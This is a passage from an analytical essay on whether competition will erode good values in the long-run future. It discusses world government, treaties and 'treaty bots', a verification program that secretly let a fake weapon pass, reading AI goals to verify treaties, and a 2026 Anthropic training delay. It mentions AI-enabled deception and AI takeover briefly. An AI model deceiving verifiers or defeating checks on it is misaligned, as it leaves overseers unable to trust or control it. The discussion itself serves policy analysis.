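Bostrom replies that this would be a wasteful and dangerous way to reach safety, and that the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. The complication still shows that eudaemonic agents might survive even if nobody planned for it, but they could get such a bargain only while they had something to offer.

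### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi considers three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. Bostrom's broad idea of a singleton covers the first and probably some forms of the second. The third would not require a common authority, because groups could ignore each other if defenders had a strong enough advantage.

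A *world government* could use force to ban practices that are advantageous but harmful in the long run. Life has become organised on larger scales over time, from single cells to animals to colonies, and human societies have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing international bodies have weak powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is trying to build nuclear weapons, but it can't force the country to stop.

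A world government could also come about through conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that starts with 15 per cent to perhaps 95 per cent. If that country gained as much relative to everyone else as Britain did, its share would still be about 76 per cent. But wealth might not be enough to conquer a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

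*Multilateral coordination* has worked without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably easier because a cheat would be sitting in somebody else's spot. Countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These agreements dealt with narrow problems, but an agreement against value erosion would have to cover any practice that gave a lasting advantage.

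*Defensive advantage* would let groups live as they liked, as the Andaman Islanders did before ships could reach them. Space might give defenders this advantage, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely. But groups that had competed hard to reach safety would still need to want what they had wanted before.

### Promises that rivals can check

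Suppose two countries claim the same 100 units of resources. They agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units and give the winner the rest. On average, the first country would get 48 units from fighting and the second would get 32, so both would do better by splitting the resources 60–40 without a war.

Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, describes two reasons why rational countries might still fight. One is that they may have different information about their strength and be unable to share it safely. For example, the United States might be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing something that would help an attacker. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, may offer a solution.

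Reliable *lie detection* would help establish facts that exist only in a leader's mind, such as whether they would really fight over a border, but current methods are poor. If AI systems come to make such decisions, they might be able to show each other their intentions directly. But new technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it would be a mistake to be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

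The other obstacle is commitment, because once the first country has its 60 units, it will be stronger and may demand more. One proposed remedy is for countries to deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose the money if they break it. Another is for rivals to jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce the agreement whatever either side later wanted.

Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the robots. Assadi illustrates the danger with a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software to check whether an object was a real nuclear weapon under a fictional disarmament treaty. The winning program looked legitimate, but it secretly changed how much data it analysed so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country using it could have received credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

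MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a more ambitious version for a world with AGI. Two countries would agree on a treaty and design their AI systems to uphold it. All military and police robots on both sides would have to obey the treaty, and each country would need a way to verify this. MacAskill thinks verification is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its neural network. He expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides because they would avoid the losses from war and economic conflict, and they wouldn't have to last forever.

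Assadi is less sure about the inspection. If future AI systems resemble today's, they may understand their own code little better than people understand their own brains. Also, even a perfect test of every declared robot would not reveal a hidden army.

More credible promises would help most with negative-sum dynamics. A treaty could restrain a locust-like agent that hadn't joined it only if the parties were strong enough to enforce it against that agent.

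Assadi also considers whether future people will have less to fight about. Each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so wealth may make compromise more attractive. But he notes that this depends on human psychology, which could change, and selection for growth would tend to change it.

### How likely is it that all three conditions fail?

Assadi turns his conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. It is the product of three numbers:

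1. the probability that there is no world government;
2. the probability that there is no strong multilateral coordination, given that there is no world government;
3. the probability that there is no strong defensive advantage, given that there is neither of the others.

He gives no figures of his own. Suppose each condition has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

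| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 34.3% |

To dismiss the possibility, a person would have to be very confident in at least one of the conditions, or fairly confident in all of them. The failures may also be linked, since a world that couldn't form a government might be bad at making treaties. If the first condition has a 70 per cent chance of being met, but each of the other two has only a 50 per cent chance once those before it have failed, the chance that all three fail is 7.5 per cent.

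The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail, which is open to doubt. New technology might keep arriving too quickly for any practice to take over, or competition might produce a world that people would have chosen anyway, as Millidge's more hopeful examples suggest. If an evolutionary future followed only half the time, 2.7 per cent would fall to about 1.4 per cent. A 20 per cent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would reduce 2.7 per cent to about 2.2 per cent.

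Other considerations raise the estimate. Each condition only makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government might allow harmful competition to continue, or it might collapse after a million years and leave most of the future to its successors.

We can also infer little from the bound about how much value is at stake, because an evolutionary future could be good and a chosen one terrible.

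### The dangers of central control

In an essay that Assadi quotes, Caplan describes the worst case as a totalitarian state that rules the whole world. There would be no free countries to show its subjects, or even its leaders, that life could be better. It could also stop progressing without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against changes that threaten the regime.

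MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator would never have to listen to an opposing moral argument. People with different moral views would also lose the chance to trade with each other.

A well-meaning world government could also do great damage. If one overlooked factor can remove most of a future's value, a single authority could impose the same mistake everywhere, leaving no independent society to show the alternative. Hanson worries that a world government would also "rot", as old firms, legal systems and software tend to do, because no competitor could replace it. The rot might eventually bring the government down, but competition would then resume.

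According to Carlsmith, a government that wanted to protect good values from fitter rivals might have to forbid anyone to create locust-like agents. It might also have to limit reproduction, economic growth, new technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Guilds and monopolies keep out newcomers who might do the job better, and a government that suppressed every potential rival could likewise keep out better ideas and better ways of living.

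Carlsmith isn't sure that such control is possible. Selection acts at many levels, so a government that restrained competition between countries would still have to watch firms, ideas and its own departments. Agents also tend to start valuing useful things such as power for their own sake, which may give them an advantage. The government would have to resist that tendency for a very long time without stopping people from learning and changing their minds.

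At Carlsmith's talk, one questioner suggested tolerating every set of values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but said people would have to check the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. Another questioner asked what would happen if a civilisation gave up competing and then met aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith accepted that it would probably lose or get drawn into an arms race, but he doubts it would meet any aliens, because he suspects life is extremely rare.

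Whether it is worth trying to restrain competition depends on how bad the competitive world would be and on what the attempt would produce, which may not be what its supporters intend. Suppose that unrestrained competition leads to a future worth 0.1 of the best feasible one, successful restraint to a future worth 0.5, and failed restraint to a tyranny worth nothing. Restraint is then the better choice if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. But if the tyranny would be as bad as success would be good, at −0.5, restraint needs more than a 60 per cent chance.

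Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned, despite the many risks. When a questioner observed that liberal democracies already place targeted limits on capitalism, he said that his view did not depart deeply from this. His conclusion supports narrow limits much more than general control. A ban on creating locust-like agents would take far less power to enforce than a limit on all growth, and would do less damage if it turned out to be a mistake.

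Assadi makes no firm recommendation, but he suggests that coordination among many powers may be a more promising goal than world government. He also suspects that value erosion is harder to prevent than more immediate dangers. The more history depends on competition rather than decisions, the more reason people have to worry about value erosion, but the less reason to think their own decisions could stop it.

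### A training delay in 2026

AI companies already face a small version of this problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow the whole field.

In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym's 2026 post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused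 For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect from Anthropic's decision to delay a training run while continuing its research. The group's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

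Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even longer waits achieve little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

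Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a more formal check in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors would verify the figures. They estimate that capping the share of computing power used to improve capabilities at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

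The case shows that a company can hold back under competitive pressure, at least briefly. It provides very little evidence about the long run, because a six-week delay is a one-time loss that a company can recover from, whereas value erosion comes from a disadvantage that lasts as long as the competition does. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. And it delayed training for safety, which serves its own interest in a way that giving up growth to protect leisure or consciousness might not.

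Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He hopes instead that good practices will spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in adopting the practice. If he is right, competition for staff currently rewards some kinds of responsible behaviour. But this reward depends on companies needing human researchers, so it would shrink if AI took over the researchers' work.
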